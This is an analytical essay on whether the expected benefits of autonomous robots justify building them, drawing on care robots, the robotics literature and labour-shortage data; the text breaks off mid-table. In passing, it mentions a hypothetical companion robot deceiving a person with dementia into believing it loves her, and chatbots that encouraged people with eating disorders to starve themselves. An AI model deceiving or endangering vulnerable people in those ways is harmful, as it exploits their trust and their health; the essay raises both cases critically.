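# Justifying autonomous robots by their benefits to individuals and societies

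## What the argument from benefit says

The argument from benefit, the usual defence of autonomous robots, is that the good people expect a robot to do for its users and for society justifies building or using it. Engineers and governments make this argument for machines as different as self-driving cars and milking robots.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a humanoid care robot called AIREC lifted a patient dummy from a bed, turned and set it down in a wheelchair unaided. Waseda University in Japan is developing AIREC with the University of Edinburgh and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Such a machine could relieve Japanese carers, who lift patients about 40 times a day on average. People over 65 make up 29.6% of Japan's population, and some estimates put the shortage of care workers at about 590,000 by 2040. But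 the dummy weighed 15 kg, the researchers had loosely fixed its wrists and knees to make it easier to handle, and the robot's shoulders are still too weak for a person of about 50 kg or more. The relief for carers has therefore been forecast but not measured. The forecast is not new, since RIBA-II, an earlier robot from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, lifted a patient in a demonstration in 2011.

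The same argument also appears at the national scale. Japan wants 10 million AI robots by 2040, when its population will probably have fallen by almost 11 million (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). The trials are more modest than the one-for-one replacement of people that these figures seem to suggest. In one trial, at a hospital in Nagoya, a wheeled humanoid carries dishes on a tray.

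### Robots, autonomy and emerging technology

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the standard definitions. A robot is a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy is the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing ...". A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps both definitions, and members of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) use the standard when they compile statistics. ISO classes an arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device", not a robot. Remote operation can be very useful, but it still occupies an operator, so forecasts based on saving staff do not apply to it.

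An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses among actions and moves or handles things without a person directing each step. Autonomy comes in degrees. AIREC's makers, for example, trained its lifting motion in simulation and then ran the learned movements on the real machine "open loop", without correcting them from sensor readings. This meets the criterion "without human intervention" better than it meets "based on current state and sensing". The benefit depends on sensing because an old person, unlike a dummy, shifts and grabs.

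Other definitions include different machines. Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011), in *Service robotics*, a framework for assessing robots outside factories, review several and point out that one would classify a modern car or aircraft as a robot. Any total for the benefits of robots therefore depends on which machines are counted.

Many autonomous robots are also an emerging technology, with uses and effects that are still largely unsettled. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) reviews the literature on innovation and identifies five attributes of such technologies: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The impact lies mostly in the future because the technology is unfinished. Farm robots, of which manufacturers had sold about 15,000 worldwide by 2008, emerged some time ago by that standard. A robot that can look after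 a frail person at home has not yet emerged, so the case for it has to rest largely on forecasts.

### Why build, as well as how

Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) begin *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* by claiming that the development of autonomous robot technology "presupposes its anticipated beneficial effect on the individuals and societies". They infer that developers must ask why they should build a robot and what the consequences would be, as well as how to build it.

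The claim can be read as a description of why developers build autonomous robots or as a norm for them to meet. The description is doubtful, because people also build robots for profit, for military advantage and out of curiosity. In the joint paper *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the philosopher Erica Neely thinks it is human nature to create things "simply because we can". The claim is more useful as a norm that whoever develops an autonomous robot owes other people an account of the good it will do. The rest of the argument has to supply that account.

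Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues contribute a table of 21 requirements, which they worked out for self-driving cars and then extended to robots in general. Ten are technical, such as safety, privacy and reliability, and eleven are social, such as accountability, fairness and dignity. For each requirement, they list the challenges and some approaches to meeting them. Almost all the requirements for cars carried over to other robots. The main addition concerns social robots, which are built to interact with people and may deceive them or lead them to become attached. The table is a good checklist of what a robot project can get wrong.

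The table helps much less with the question of why to build. Its row on beneficence, the requirement to do good, describes the challenge as establishing values and priorities and building shared public values into the technology, while taking minority interests into account. The approach it lists consists of initiatives such as "AI for good", which illustrate the expectation that technology should do good. The row doesn't specify what to measure, what to compare the robot with, or how much good is enough. By contrast, the positive risk balance for self-driving cars requires them to cause less harm overall than human drivers would, and data could show that they don't. The table also doesn't settle how to trade one requirement against another. The three authors each ranked the requirements for six classes of robot, from transport to entertainment, and their rankings differed. They leave the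 weighing to interdisciplinary teams in each context.

### The premises

Written out, the argument from benefit needs four premises:

1. The robot will bring some benefit, B.
2. B would not come as well, or as cheaply, in another way.
3. If B comes, the harms that come with it are smaller than B, and people share the benefits and harms fairly.
4. The robot wrongs nobody in a way that benefit cannot excuse.

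Any of these can be false while the rest are true.

AIREC could fail to bring the benefit even if it is safe, nobody objects to it and no other device lifts patients as well. If its shoulders never become strong enough to lift an adult, carers will go on lifting patients themselves.

A robot can also work perfectly and still be the wrong purchase, because a simpler device may meet the need. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, discuss the example of a dishwasher, which cleans dishes inside a closed box and so cannot hit anybody, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might. Japanese care homes may be making a comparable choice. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 66.7% of residential facilities use a bed sensor every day and only 9.1% a transfer aid, although transfer aids attract better subsidies. These figures suggest that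 homes trying to relieve their staff often start with something simpler than a lifting robot. They do not show that sensors replace such robots, since a bed sensor cannot lift anybody.

Some robots bring a benefit that nothing else would, but do too much damage or harm the wrong people. Decker and colleagues ask whether those who bear the costs of a service robot also receive the revenues. The same question applies to risk, because a self-driving car transports only its passengers but endangers pedestrians too. Formosa and Ryan mention a remedy proposed by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, a compulsory tax or insurance that all users of such cars would pay to cover the risk they impose on others.

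The premise about wrongs is different in kind, because a robot could wrong someone without harming her. A companion robot might make a woman with dementia happier by leading her to believe that it loves her. Her happiness would be real, no cheaper device would produce it, and she would suffer no detectable harm. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who develop ethical principles for machines, still hold, in their part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, that deliberately fooling vulnerable people in this way is wrong. Formosa and Ryan compare such a robot to an actor and see no moral problem where people know at some level that the feelings are pretended. But they make an exception for young children, who cannot tell the difference, and the same exception would seem to cover the woman with dementia. The philosopher John Tasioulas also raises questions about robots that bear on this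 premise, including what people lose when a machine takes over a human task.

Much of the argument fits into a single comparison. Let *p* be the chance that B arrives, *H* the expected harms and costs of the robot, and *B′* and *H′* the expected benefit and harms of the best alternative. The robot comes out ahead if

*pB − H > B′ − H′*

A larger or more likely benefit can make up for more harm here, but not for an unfair division, because the formula contains only totals. It also cannot make up for the kind of wrong the Andersons have in mind, which is not a quantity of harm.

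### Research, sale and use

"Building a robot" can mean building it for research, for sale or for deployment, and an argument that justifies one of these may not justify the next. Research produces knowledge and exposes few people to risk. A 15 kg dummy is adequate for that purpose, since the team learned whether a motion trained in simulation would work on a real machine. Building for sale gives the robot to people its makers will never meet. Deployment puts it in a particular place, where some of the people around it never agreed to have it there.

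The same technology can be justified in one place and not in another. Decker and colleagues report that, of the 77,000 service robots sold worldwide for commercial use by the end of 2010, 30% went to defence, rescue and security and 25% to agriculture. In those settings, trained people supervise the machines or the surroundings are protected. A private flat has little of either, and its occupant may be unable to follow the manual or may overestimate what the robot can do. A good safety record in cowsheds is therefore weak evidence that a robot would be safe in a flat.

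The argument can also be made for a weaker conclusion, that building or using the robot is permitted, or for a stronger one, that it is required. Writers often slide from one to the other. Adam Poulsen, in the joint paper, first says that robots with moral reasoning might be useful where carers are scarce, then that they will become necessary. Formosa and Ryan say there are very strong moral reasons for self-driving cars because the cars could save thousands of lives each year. Such reasons are at least a step towards a duty.

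Comparing a robot with the alternatives matters more when its benefits are supposed to make it obligatory than when they are supposed to make it permissible. A company that spends its own money on a harmless but mediocre robot doesn't need to show that nothing better exists, but a ministry that says it *must* buy care robots does. If more staff or a ceiling hoist would serve as well, the ministry's duty (if there is one) is to relieve the carers, and the robot is one of several ways to do that.

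### Who has to give reasons

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what should happen when the evidence is thin. The fullest published dispute concerns artificial moral agents, which are robots that reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine and reject each of the usual reasons for building such machines, and conclude that the burden of proof lies with the builders. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills until someone offers better reasons, but would let academics go on studying them.

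Some of their objections are strong. They answer the argument that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people by pointing out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and that nobody proposes to give either moral reasoning. They dispute the claim that robots with moral reasoning are inevitable by citing Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the human operator. They respond to the argument from complexity, that engineers cannot foresee everything a sophisticated robot will do, by saying that one can restrict where it operates.

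Formosa and Ryan answer each point. They argue that safety features are not enough when a robot must weigh one person's safety against another's, when doing nothing lets harm happen, or when safety conflicts with something else of value, as when a patient refuses medicine. They also argue that a self-driving car has no time to consult a human in an emergency, and that confining it to special zones would leave people elsewhere with human drivers, who are more dangerous. These replies work for some robots, but they do not show that most robots need moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge this, giving the example of a toaster, which should just be safe.

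Poulsen and colleagues reply in seven separate contributions. The roboticist Alan Winfield agrees that explicitly ethical robots are not inevitable, but calls the demand to halt their commercial development "premature", since at the time none had begun and only a few laboratory prototypes existed. One could also take this as a reason for a moratorium, which costs least before anybody has invested. Winfield regards the research as science and remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. The Andersons, writing together, appeal to the shortage of carers, but on the condition that machines should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on the right thing to do. Neely thinks it unreasonable to wait until philosophers have settled ethics, because people have to act without settled ethics every day. The research has continued. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making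 in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), for example, works towards robots that infer moral obligations from reasons and keep their behaviour in line with them.

Underlying the individual exchanges is the question of whether new machines need a justification before they are built. If van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that every reason offered so far is bad, then nobody has shown that these robots are worth building. It follows that building them should stop only if new machines do need a prior justification. Under a presumption in favour of innovation, builders would be free to continue.

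There are some reasons to accept that presumption. Formosa and Ryan observe that society does not normally require a line of research to prove that it maximises utility compared with every alternative, so it would be odd to start with robots. Benefit is also hardest to prove while a technology is emerging, and requiring proof at the outset would prevent the trials that could provide it. If a robot would have saved lives, delaying it also leads to deaths. Decker and colleagues see a similar problem in liability law, where overly strict rules can keep service robots off the market and overly lax ones let defective robots through and increase distrust.

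However, the people exposed to a robot often did not choose it, and its makers usually know more about its faults than anyone else. Both concerns matter much more in a care home than in a laboratory. The burden of justification should therefore probably grow with exposure. It should be light for research, much heavier for sale, and heaviest for use among people who cannot refuse or walk away. The two sides are closer to this view than their papers' titles suggest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins exempt academic study, and Formosa and Ryan point out that a single machine in a laboratory does not erode anybody's moral skills, whereas widespread use might. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about moving robots from the laboratory to the market.

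### Responsible robotics

RoboTIPS, a project of Oxford and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, studies accidents involving social robots. In an account published by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), the project defines responsible robotics as applying responsible innovation to the design, manufacture, operation, repair and recycling of robots, with the aim of "the most benefit to individuals and society" and as little harm as possible to the environment. Responsible innovation here means anticipating consequences, involving the public and other stakeholders from the start, and changing course as new knowledge emerges.

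The definition usefully covers a robot's whole life, including its scrapping. It is stricter than the argument from benefit in one way, since "the most benefit" is more than enough benefit to outweigh the harm. It is looser in two other ways. A developer can meet it by seeking the most benefit without achieving it, and the only harm it mentions is harm to the environment, so injuries and unfair burdens count only as reductions in the benefit to individuals and society.

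The RoboTIPS project proposes an "ethical black box", a recorder that keeps a time-stamped log of a robot's sensor data, internal state and key decisions. Investigators would use the log together with the testimony of witnesses and experts. In the project's imagined example, a family learns by phone that an elderly relative has been found unconscious on the floor while her care robot bumps aimlessly to and fro. Without the recorder, the family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what had happened. The recorder is meant for accident investigation, but its logs could also help to check whether a robot did the work on which its makers had based their forecast of benefit.

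## Checking that the need is real

The first premise of the argument from benefit is that the robot will bring some benefit, which is hard to test when stated so generally. "Robots will help old people" would be true if one robot helped one old person once. To make the claim testable, proponents have to specify whom the robot will help, with what, and by how much, and who says that these people need the help.

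An example from a care home in Wuzhen, in eastern China, comes fairly close to showing a real need. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news portal, describes the home's mobile shower system for residents who cannot leave their beds. Zhong Yueying, who runs the home, says that bathing such a resident used to take two carers, exhausted them and risked a fall, and that one carer can now do it. The example is specific about the people, the task and the number of carers saved, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from the manager. A carer who now works alone, or a resident being bathed, might give a different account.

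The amount of work saved also needs checking. If two carers used to spend *t* minutes each on a bath and one carer now spends *u* minutes, including fetching and cleaning the machine, the home saves *2t − u* minutes of work. It saves nothing if the one carer takes twice as long. Zhong adds that staff can spend the saved time talking to residents. This is a separate claim, which a home could check against its rota.

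### Dull, dirty and dangerous work

Roboticists commonly describe the jobs that robots should take over as "dull, dirty and dangerous". The Stanford Emerging Technology Review still describes robots as working mainly on such tasks, and its examples include manufacturing, food production and transportation. But these are whole industries, and each includes some jobs that people like as well as some that they leave as soon as they can.

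To find out what researchers mean by "dull, dirty and dangerous", Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, 2026) searched three publication databases and kept 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that mention the phrase. They extracted every sentence with the key terms, plus three sentences on either side, and one of them noted the jobs, tasks and definitions. Only 25 papers (2.7%) defined any of the terms, and 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. In total, 194 papers (about 21%) cited a source for the phrase, but the team found a formal definition behind only 15 of those citations.

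Most of the careful definitions come from military aviation. Under a definition from 2000, a mission is dull if it lasts too long for a pilot to endure, and dirty if chemical or biological contamination makes it too risky to send a crew. These are good reasons to build a drone, but they hardly apply in a warehouse or a care home. A paper from 2020 uses a much vaguer description, "social roles that users may not be interested in taking on themselves", which could cover almost anything.

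The percentages probably make the papers look slightly worse than they are. A paper counts as not naming a job if it describes one carefully but several paragraphs away from the phrase, and no second person checked the coding. The search also left out books, industry and government. Even if the true share of papers with a definition were five times as high, it would still be under 14%. Nakajima and colleagues, who work at a robotics laboratory, worry that the phrase creates an illusion of consensus while roboticists rely on their personal beliefs about other people's jobs.

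They take their own definitions from the social sciences and apply them to refuse collection, which seems to fit all three. The figures below are for the United States.

| Term | Definition | Refuse and recycling collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Work that results in injury or risk of harm | Injury and illness rate 3.6 times the national average, and 1.4 times that of other transport and material-moving jobs |
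| Dirty | Work that is physically, socially or morally tainted | Prestige score of 34.22 out of 100, against 25.41 for embalmers and 46.5 for personal care aides |
| Dull | Work that is repetitive and lacking in autonomy | 57% report continual repetitive motions; 39% report freedom to set tasks, priorities or goals |

The evidence of danger is the strongest, and the real injury rate may be higher than the recorded one. Some studies estimate that administrative databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries, partly because workers are afraid to report them or cannot afford time off. In the Global South, where more than 75% of waste workers have informal jobs, the records are even poorer and injury rates are likely to be much higher. Anyone who uses such statistics should look at several years and more than one source. Very few people train elephants, for example, so a couple of deaths can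 make elephant training look like the deadliest job in the country for a year.

The label "dirty" mostly reflects stigma. Work can carry social taint because it is servile or involves stigmatised groups, or moral taint because people consider it sinful or intrusive, as with debt collection. In one study in Bogotá and Durban, 80% of waste pickers reported repeated harassment by the public. That is a real harm, but it doesn't clearly show a need for robots, since a change in the public's behaviour could also end it.

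The figures on dullness, 57% and 39%, are harder to interpret because Nakajima and colleagues give no comparison with other occupations. They put more weight on what workers say. Collectors find their routes repetitive, but they enjoy meeting people along the way and doing varied tasks, such as inspecting and driving the truck, lifting bins and spotting badly sorted waste. An ethnography of New York's sanitation workers describes a private vocabulary, mutual aid groups and unofficial "house rules" that counter those of management.

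The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends automated side-loading trucks for waste collection. These trucks make the job less dangerous but, by the definition in the table, more dull. A hydraulic arm picks up and empties the bins, which prevents back injuries and muscle strains. The truck needs only a driver, who sits alone in the cab with a joystick and has fewer kinds of task to do. Cameras and sensors may also leave the driver feeling watched.

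A claim that the truck relieves people of dull, dirty and dangerous work would therefore be partly false, but a claim that it prevents back injuries among collectors could well be true. The truck could still be justified, since a back injury can last for life and plenty of collectors might give up some company to avoid one. The collectors are the people to ask, and asking them would cost far less than buying a fleet of trucks.

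Nakajima and colleagues provide a worksheet for doing this with other jobs. It has a column for each of the three terms and a fourth for what workers see as good and bad about the job. They had not yet tested it with roboticists, and they acknowledge that people tend not to use such toolkits when adapting them takes much effort. In a summary for the RAI Institute, where they work, they add that the phrase is only one way of choosing what to automate, and that economic impact is another.

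### Arguments that skip the workers

Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, reject five common arguments for automation: that nobody wants the jobs, that labour is short, that robots will augment workers instead of replacing them, that new and better jobs will appear, and that everyone will have more leisure. Riek is a roboticist and Irani a social scientist, both at the University of California, San Diego. They describe their paper as "a motivated literature review" and borrow its form from union organisers, who "inoculate" workers by presenting a familiar claim together with the case against it. They therefore set out to find evidence against these arguments, and a fair reader has to look for the evidence in favour. They also direct the paper mainly at North America, where they think unions and the state have struggled to restrain speculative automation.

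Riek and Irani answer the claim that nobody wants these jobs by arguing that a job is often dirty or dull because of bad conditions. Looking after children or old people can be safe and caring work if carers have proper equipment, enough time and decent pay. A dull job becomes more interesting when workers control its pace. Riek and Irani also cite research in which oil-rig workers, sanitation workers and gravediggers usually saw themselves in a positive light. But they concede that there is "little dispute" that robots suit highly toxic and dangerous work, such as cleaning up hazardous waste or demining war zones.

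That concession applies to more kinds of work than Riek and Irani acknowledge, because danger comes in degrees. Refuse collection is much less dangerous than demining, but collectors who take pride in the work can still hurt their backs, and some of that pride may be a way of coping with stigma. The best reply to Riek and Irani is probably to consider tasks rather than whole jobs, since a collector can be attached to the job and still be glad never to lift another bin.

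The promise to augment workers seems to respect this, since the robot lifts and fetches and the person does the rest. Riek and Irani doubt that employers can keep the robot's work separate from the person's. They cite human-resources staff at the bank JP Morgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise, who worked closely with AI tools for a year and found that they had automated key parts of their own jobs. They also describe the Hug, a patient-transfer robot that a Japanese nursing home put in a closet within days of its arrival. Residents found it uncomfortable, and it interfered with the hands-on care that the carers valued most.

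The tools at Chase and Symrise learned the work well enough to threaten jobs, whereas the Hug did it too badly to threaten anyone's. The first two are software, so they tell us little about machines that have to lift a person. A defender of augmentation could point out that a device that lets one carer do the work of two displaces nobody in a home with unfilled posts, but in a fully staffed home it might lead to somebody losing their job. The promise of augmentation is therefore a promise about what the manager will do with the hours saved, and the manager could put it in writing before buying the device.

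On new and better jobs, Riek and Irani cite an estimate that automation has displaced more work than it has created in the past 30 years. Many of the new jobs consist of minding machines. At one automated recycling plant, workers have to step in when the AI can't handle bags wet from rain. Retraining is often promised in compensation, but a McKinsey survey of more than 300 executives found that very few companies had invested in it, although most of the executives thought it was of the utmost importance.

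The industry replies that this counts only part of the effect. In its position paper *The Impact of Robots* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics argues that automation creates jobs by raising productivity. According to Food Processing's *Top 6 impacts of robots, revealed in IFR position paper* (2026), the federation distinguishes three effects: robots displace people from some tasks, make firms more productive, and create new work. This is a reasonable way to frame the question, but only measurements of jobs and wages can show the net effect.

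Riek and Irani's own paper also contains a good reply. It recounts the journalist Simon Head's visit to a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, where managers send specifications to trained machinists, who decide how to make the part on advanced machine tools. Strong unions protect this arrangement. At Caterpillar and John Deere in the United States, Head found that engineers dictated the process in detail and machinists carried it out, with worse results for quality. Automation evidently can go with good jobs, but it doesn't create them by itself, so anyone who promises good jobs should name the arrangement that will make them good.

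The argument that robots will give people more leisure has the longest record. Historians broadly agree that washing machines, refrigerators and dishwashers did not reduce the time Americans spent on housework, because people used the time saved to meet higher standards of cleanliness. Riek and Irani compare this to widening a motorway, which attracts more traffic. They argue that workers gain free time only if they have the power to demand it.

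Cleaner clothes are arguably a benefit too, even if nobody gained any free time. Higher productivity also makes shorter hours affordable, which is why the United Auto Workers union has called for a shorter week. Jacobin's *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* goes further, arguing from the left that automation is compatible with a good life if states and worker-owned enterprises direct it to public ends. Both positions are consistent with Riek and Irani's view that the machine alone isn't enough, since employers and legislators would have to provide the leisure that a builder promises.

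### Labour shortages and ageing

Their remaining target is the argument that a shortage of workers makes robots necessary. The Japanese robot plan that Udinmwen reports rests on this argument, and the industry uses it regularly. In *Labor Shortage*, a release aimed at small and midsized firms, the International Federation of Robotics' general secretary, Susanne Bieller, calls the lack of skilled labour "a strong driver for automation in many countries". HCAMag's *Robots expected to become 'allies' in closing labour gaps* reports the federation's forecast that workers will accept robots as "allies" because the machines relieve shortages, take over routine tasks and open up careers.

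Riek and Irani accept that shortages exist but say the causes are rarely technological. Teachers leave because of burnout and pay that does not cover the cost of living. The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, blames understaffed public services on low property and commercial taxes. Treating such a shortage with technology can do harm. Companies have offered chatbots to people who could not get counselling, and some of the chatbots encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves. Riek and Irani add that care robots could also give Japan's robot makers a new market, so the Japanese government has a motive besides care.

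Their point is partly that a shortage can depend on pay, since employers who cannot fill a post at the current wage might fill it at a higher one. This objection is strong where one sector pays badly and others don't, but weaker where the whole workforce is shrinking, because a care home that raises its wages then takes its new carers from a hospital or a school. Some people might come out of retirement or from abroad, but at some point higher pay only moves the shortage from one employer to another.

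How far ageing has taken countries towards that point is a matter of data, and the figures that people quote are not always the ones they need:

- China had about 320 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025 and expects more than 400 million by 2035, according to official statistics that Chen reports. A study of the profession puts the gap in care staff at more than five million within five years.
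- In 31 member countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, there are on average 5 long-term care workers per 100 people over 65, about the same as a decade ago. Industrialised countries would need over 60% more care workers by 2040 to keep today's ratio of carers to patients. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers*, relays both figures at second hand.
- South Korea's population will fall from 51.8 million to 36.2 million by 2072, on the forecast in the South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026).

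The Korean figure is the most dramatic but the least useful, because a country with 30% fewer people also has fewer customers, including for the unstaffed café in Seoul where a robot arm makes the coffee. The relevant measure is the number of working-age people for each person who depends on them. The Chinese total of 320 million includes people who do not need physical care, such as a 68-year-old man in Ordos who stops at a health centre for a quick check before his walk.

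The 60% figure is closer to a measure of need because it refers to care workers. If the workload grows by 60% and the number of carers stays the same, robots would have to cut the time each unit of care takes by 37.5%. Suppose bathing takes up a tenth of carers' time and a machine halves that work. The machine would then save 5%. That saving may be well worth having, but a ministry that cites the whole gap to justify one device greatly overstates what that device can do.

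It is also unclear whether robots can help the industries that ageing hurts most. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that robots and AI substitute most readily for jobs in industries with younger workforces, such as finance. There is less scope for substitution in industries that employ many people and have older workforces, such as agriculture and health. This is a good reason to research better care robots, but a much weaker reason to buy the robots now on sale.

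On balance, in Japan and South Korea the argument from shortage is better than Riek and Irani allow, but where the problem is that employers pay too little, it is about as bad as they say. Even where it works, it depends on a forecast of other people's choices. If a country raises carers' pay or admits more carers from abroad, a robot designed for a ward with no staff may arrive on one that has plenty. *Haunted by design* (Swierczynski and Lang, 2026) calls the unexamined assumptions about future labour and care that designers build into robots "ghost scenarios", and recommends planning for several plausible futures.

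### Inevitability as a substitute for need

Some writers avoid the question of need by saying that the robots are coming anyway. In *Robots are Increasingly*, Gamboa (2025) assembles a poem from the opening sentences of robotics papers, which repeatedly describe robots as "increasingly" present in daily life. She thinks this is mostly untrue of social robots, which rarely leave the laboratory and are often discontinued by the companies that make them. One study of the literature opens by saying that robotics is becoming ubiquitous and cites the growing number of publications as evidence of interest, but Gamboa points out that an increase in papers about social robots does not mean there are more of these robots.

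The phrase also lets researchers argue for funding without showing that anyone wanted a robot in the lift. If people are bound to meet robots in lifts, somebody has to study how those meetings should go. Gamboa proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would stop presenting technology as inevitable.

She chose her sentences to make a point, so the poem cannot show how common such sentences are. She also admits to having written them "plenty of times", and finds nothing wrong with the word itself. She agrees that it is true of drones, but objects that their spread is harmful and that people can resist it. Residents of Canberra, for example, organised against Google's delivery drones, and the company stopped flying them in the area.

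Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, finds the same assumption of inevitability in the themes of the two main conferences on human-robot interaction, HRI and RO-MAN. RO-MAN's 2026 theme is "Realizing Human-Robot Symbiosis with AI", and HRI's 2010 theme already described robots as becoming part of everyday social life. Thill, who works in the field, argues that the assumption damages its research. He says researchers ask people which robot they prefer, but not whether they want one, and can study any scenario they like because any scenario might come true.

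Assuming that robots are certain to arrive may delay them. A researcher who assumes this can study how people would react to a robot with some ability and leave it to others to build that ability. Many experiments use a hidden human operator to fake what the robot cannot do. Developers originally used this method, called Wizard of Oz, to collect data so that they could gradually replace the operator with software. Thill says that human-robot interaction researchers have largely dropped that last step. Meanwhile, restaurants have bought waiter robots that seem to use almost nothing from the many studies of such robots, and customers just try to take their food off the tray before the robot leaves.

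Thill suggests testing a paper by asking whether it would still contribute anything if a society full of social robots never arrived. Studies of existing robots pass, as do most technical advances and experiments that use robots to learn about human cognition. So do the two older papers that won HRI's Test of Time awards in 2026, one on common metrics and the other on how people read a robot's movements. He regards passing as necessary but not sufficient for a paper to be worthwhile.

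The argument from benefit can be tested in a similar way, by asking whether the need would still exist if nobody ever built the robot. Carers in Japan would still have to lift patients, so that need passes. The need to make the public comfortable with robots fails, because it exists only if the robots do. The test is fair to inventions that nobody has asked for, because people can describe the trouble a machine would save them even when they cannot imagine the machine.

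Defenders of robotics would say that critics mistake roboticists' motives. In "Robotics needs to get political" (Robohub, 2015), Alan Winfield writes that most roboticists have high ideals and firmly believe their robots will benefit society. His colleagues in Bristol were working on surgical robots, search and rescue, and cheap prosthetic hands for amputees. It is easy to say whom a prosthetic hand helps, and with what. But Winfield also says he used to be an idealist who thought brilliant inventions would improve society just by being brilliant. He fears that robots may end up enriching the richest 0.1%.

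The organisers of HRI 2026, whom Thill quotes, say that robots could bring positive change in healthcare, transport and agriculture, but only if researchers engage properly with the people who would use them. They also want to avoid creating disruptions or inequalities. Their position is more open than Thill's summary suggests, since proper engagement might include hearing people refuse the robots. However, their final aim is to make robots "more willingly adopted", which largely assumes that people should accept them.

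A better defence is that someone has to prepare for the problems robots might cause. If delivery robots might one day block pavements for people in wheelchairs, researchers should study the problem before it happens. This argument assumes only that the robots may come. Thill doesn't dispute it, since he objects to treating one future as certain, not to thinking about possible ones.

### How often researchers cite a social goal

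*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) surveys nearly 50,000 robotics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2015 and early 2026. It used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to determine from each paper's full text whether it mentioned social or ecological impacts and whether a sustainability goal motivated it. The goals were the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty, hunger, health and decent work as well as the climate. Researchers could have social motives that they express in other terms.

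Under 5% of the papers gave such a goal as a motive. About 6% mentioned social impact of any kind, and under 2% mentioned ecological impact. 33 papers (0.07%) referred to the UN goals by name. The number of papers grew from 80 in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026, but the proportions hardly changed.

The model also classified 99.7% of the papers as relevant to one of the goals. The survey presents this as a sign of the field's potential, but notes that the goals are broad enough to cover nearly any technical advance. That breadth seems the better explanation. When almost every paper counts as relevant, relevance does not distinguish a useful robot from a useless one, so the gap between relevance and motive is less alarming than it looks.

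The low share of stated motives is more reliable, though a language model can misread a paper. The four models that the team compared differed on what counted as a motive but showed the same overall pattern. The share measures only what researchers write, and faster path planning may save a good deal of energy even if the paper on it doesn't mention this. The differences between topics are more informative. Among papers relevant to ending hunger, 30% gave that as a motive. For health the share was well above 10%, but for industry and innovation it was under 2%. Researchers seem more likely to name a need when they work on farms or in hospitals, where it is easier to see who has it.

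The survey recommends that papers state their broader impacts and the UN goals they support, and it offers an online tool that identifies the goals for unsure researchers. It asks researchers to consider these at the start of a project rather than add them afterwards. But a tool that can find a goal for nearly every paper makes adding one afterwards very easy, and "supports Goal 9" could soon become as routine as "dull, dirty and dangerous". A statement of whom the robot would help, and how anyone knows that those people want it, would be harder to generate and more useful for judging the case.

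## Comparing the robot with other ways to meet the need

Even when the need is real, a robot is only one way to meet it. The second premise is that nothing else would do so as well or as cheaply. Testing this premise means comparing the robot with an alternative, which may be current practice, a simpler device, more staff, or doing nothing, and the result often depends on which alternative is chosen.

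People who call a robot "better than nothing" treat the benefits and harms of the alternative, *B′* and *H′*, as zero. Almost any harmless device that people enjoy would pass that test. The test is reasonable in early research, when the question is whether the robot has any effect. But a buyer needs to know whether the robot is better than the best alternative the same money could buy.

The available alternatives to a robot depend on who is deciding. A nurse with an upset resident might be able to choose between a robot and a soft toy. Her manager could spend the money for a robot on training staff instead, and a ministry could raise carers' pay. A robot may therefore be the nurse's best option but a poor one for the ministry.

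### A robot seal and the same seal switched off

PARO is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal, about as heavy as a newborn baby. It has five sensors and responds to people by moving its flippers and tail, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal noises. Care homes use it with people who have dementia, particularly where live animals would be impractical.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, compared PARO with two alternatives among 415 residents diagnosed with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes rather than individual residents so that no group would encounter another group's seal. Nine homes (138 residents) received the working seal, ten (140 residents) received the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine (137 residents) continued as usual. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a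 research assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction and collected it 15 minutes later. Trained coders measured engagement, mood and agitation from videos, and care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire.

The table gives the results at ten weeks as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of their scores. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

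| Outcome | Working seal against switched-off seal | Working seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable |
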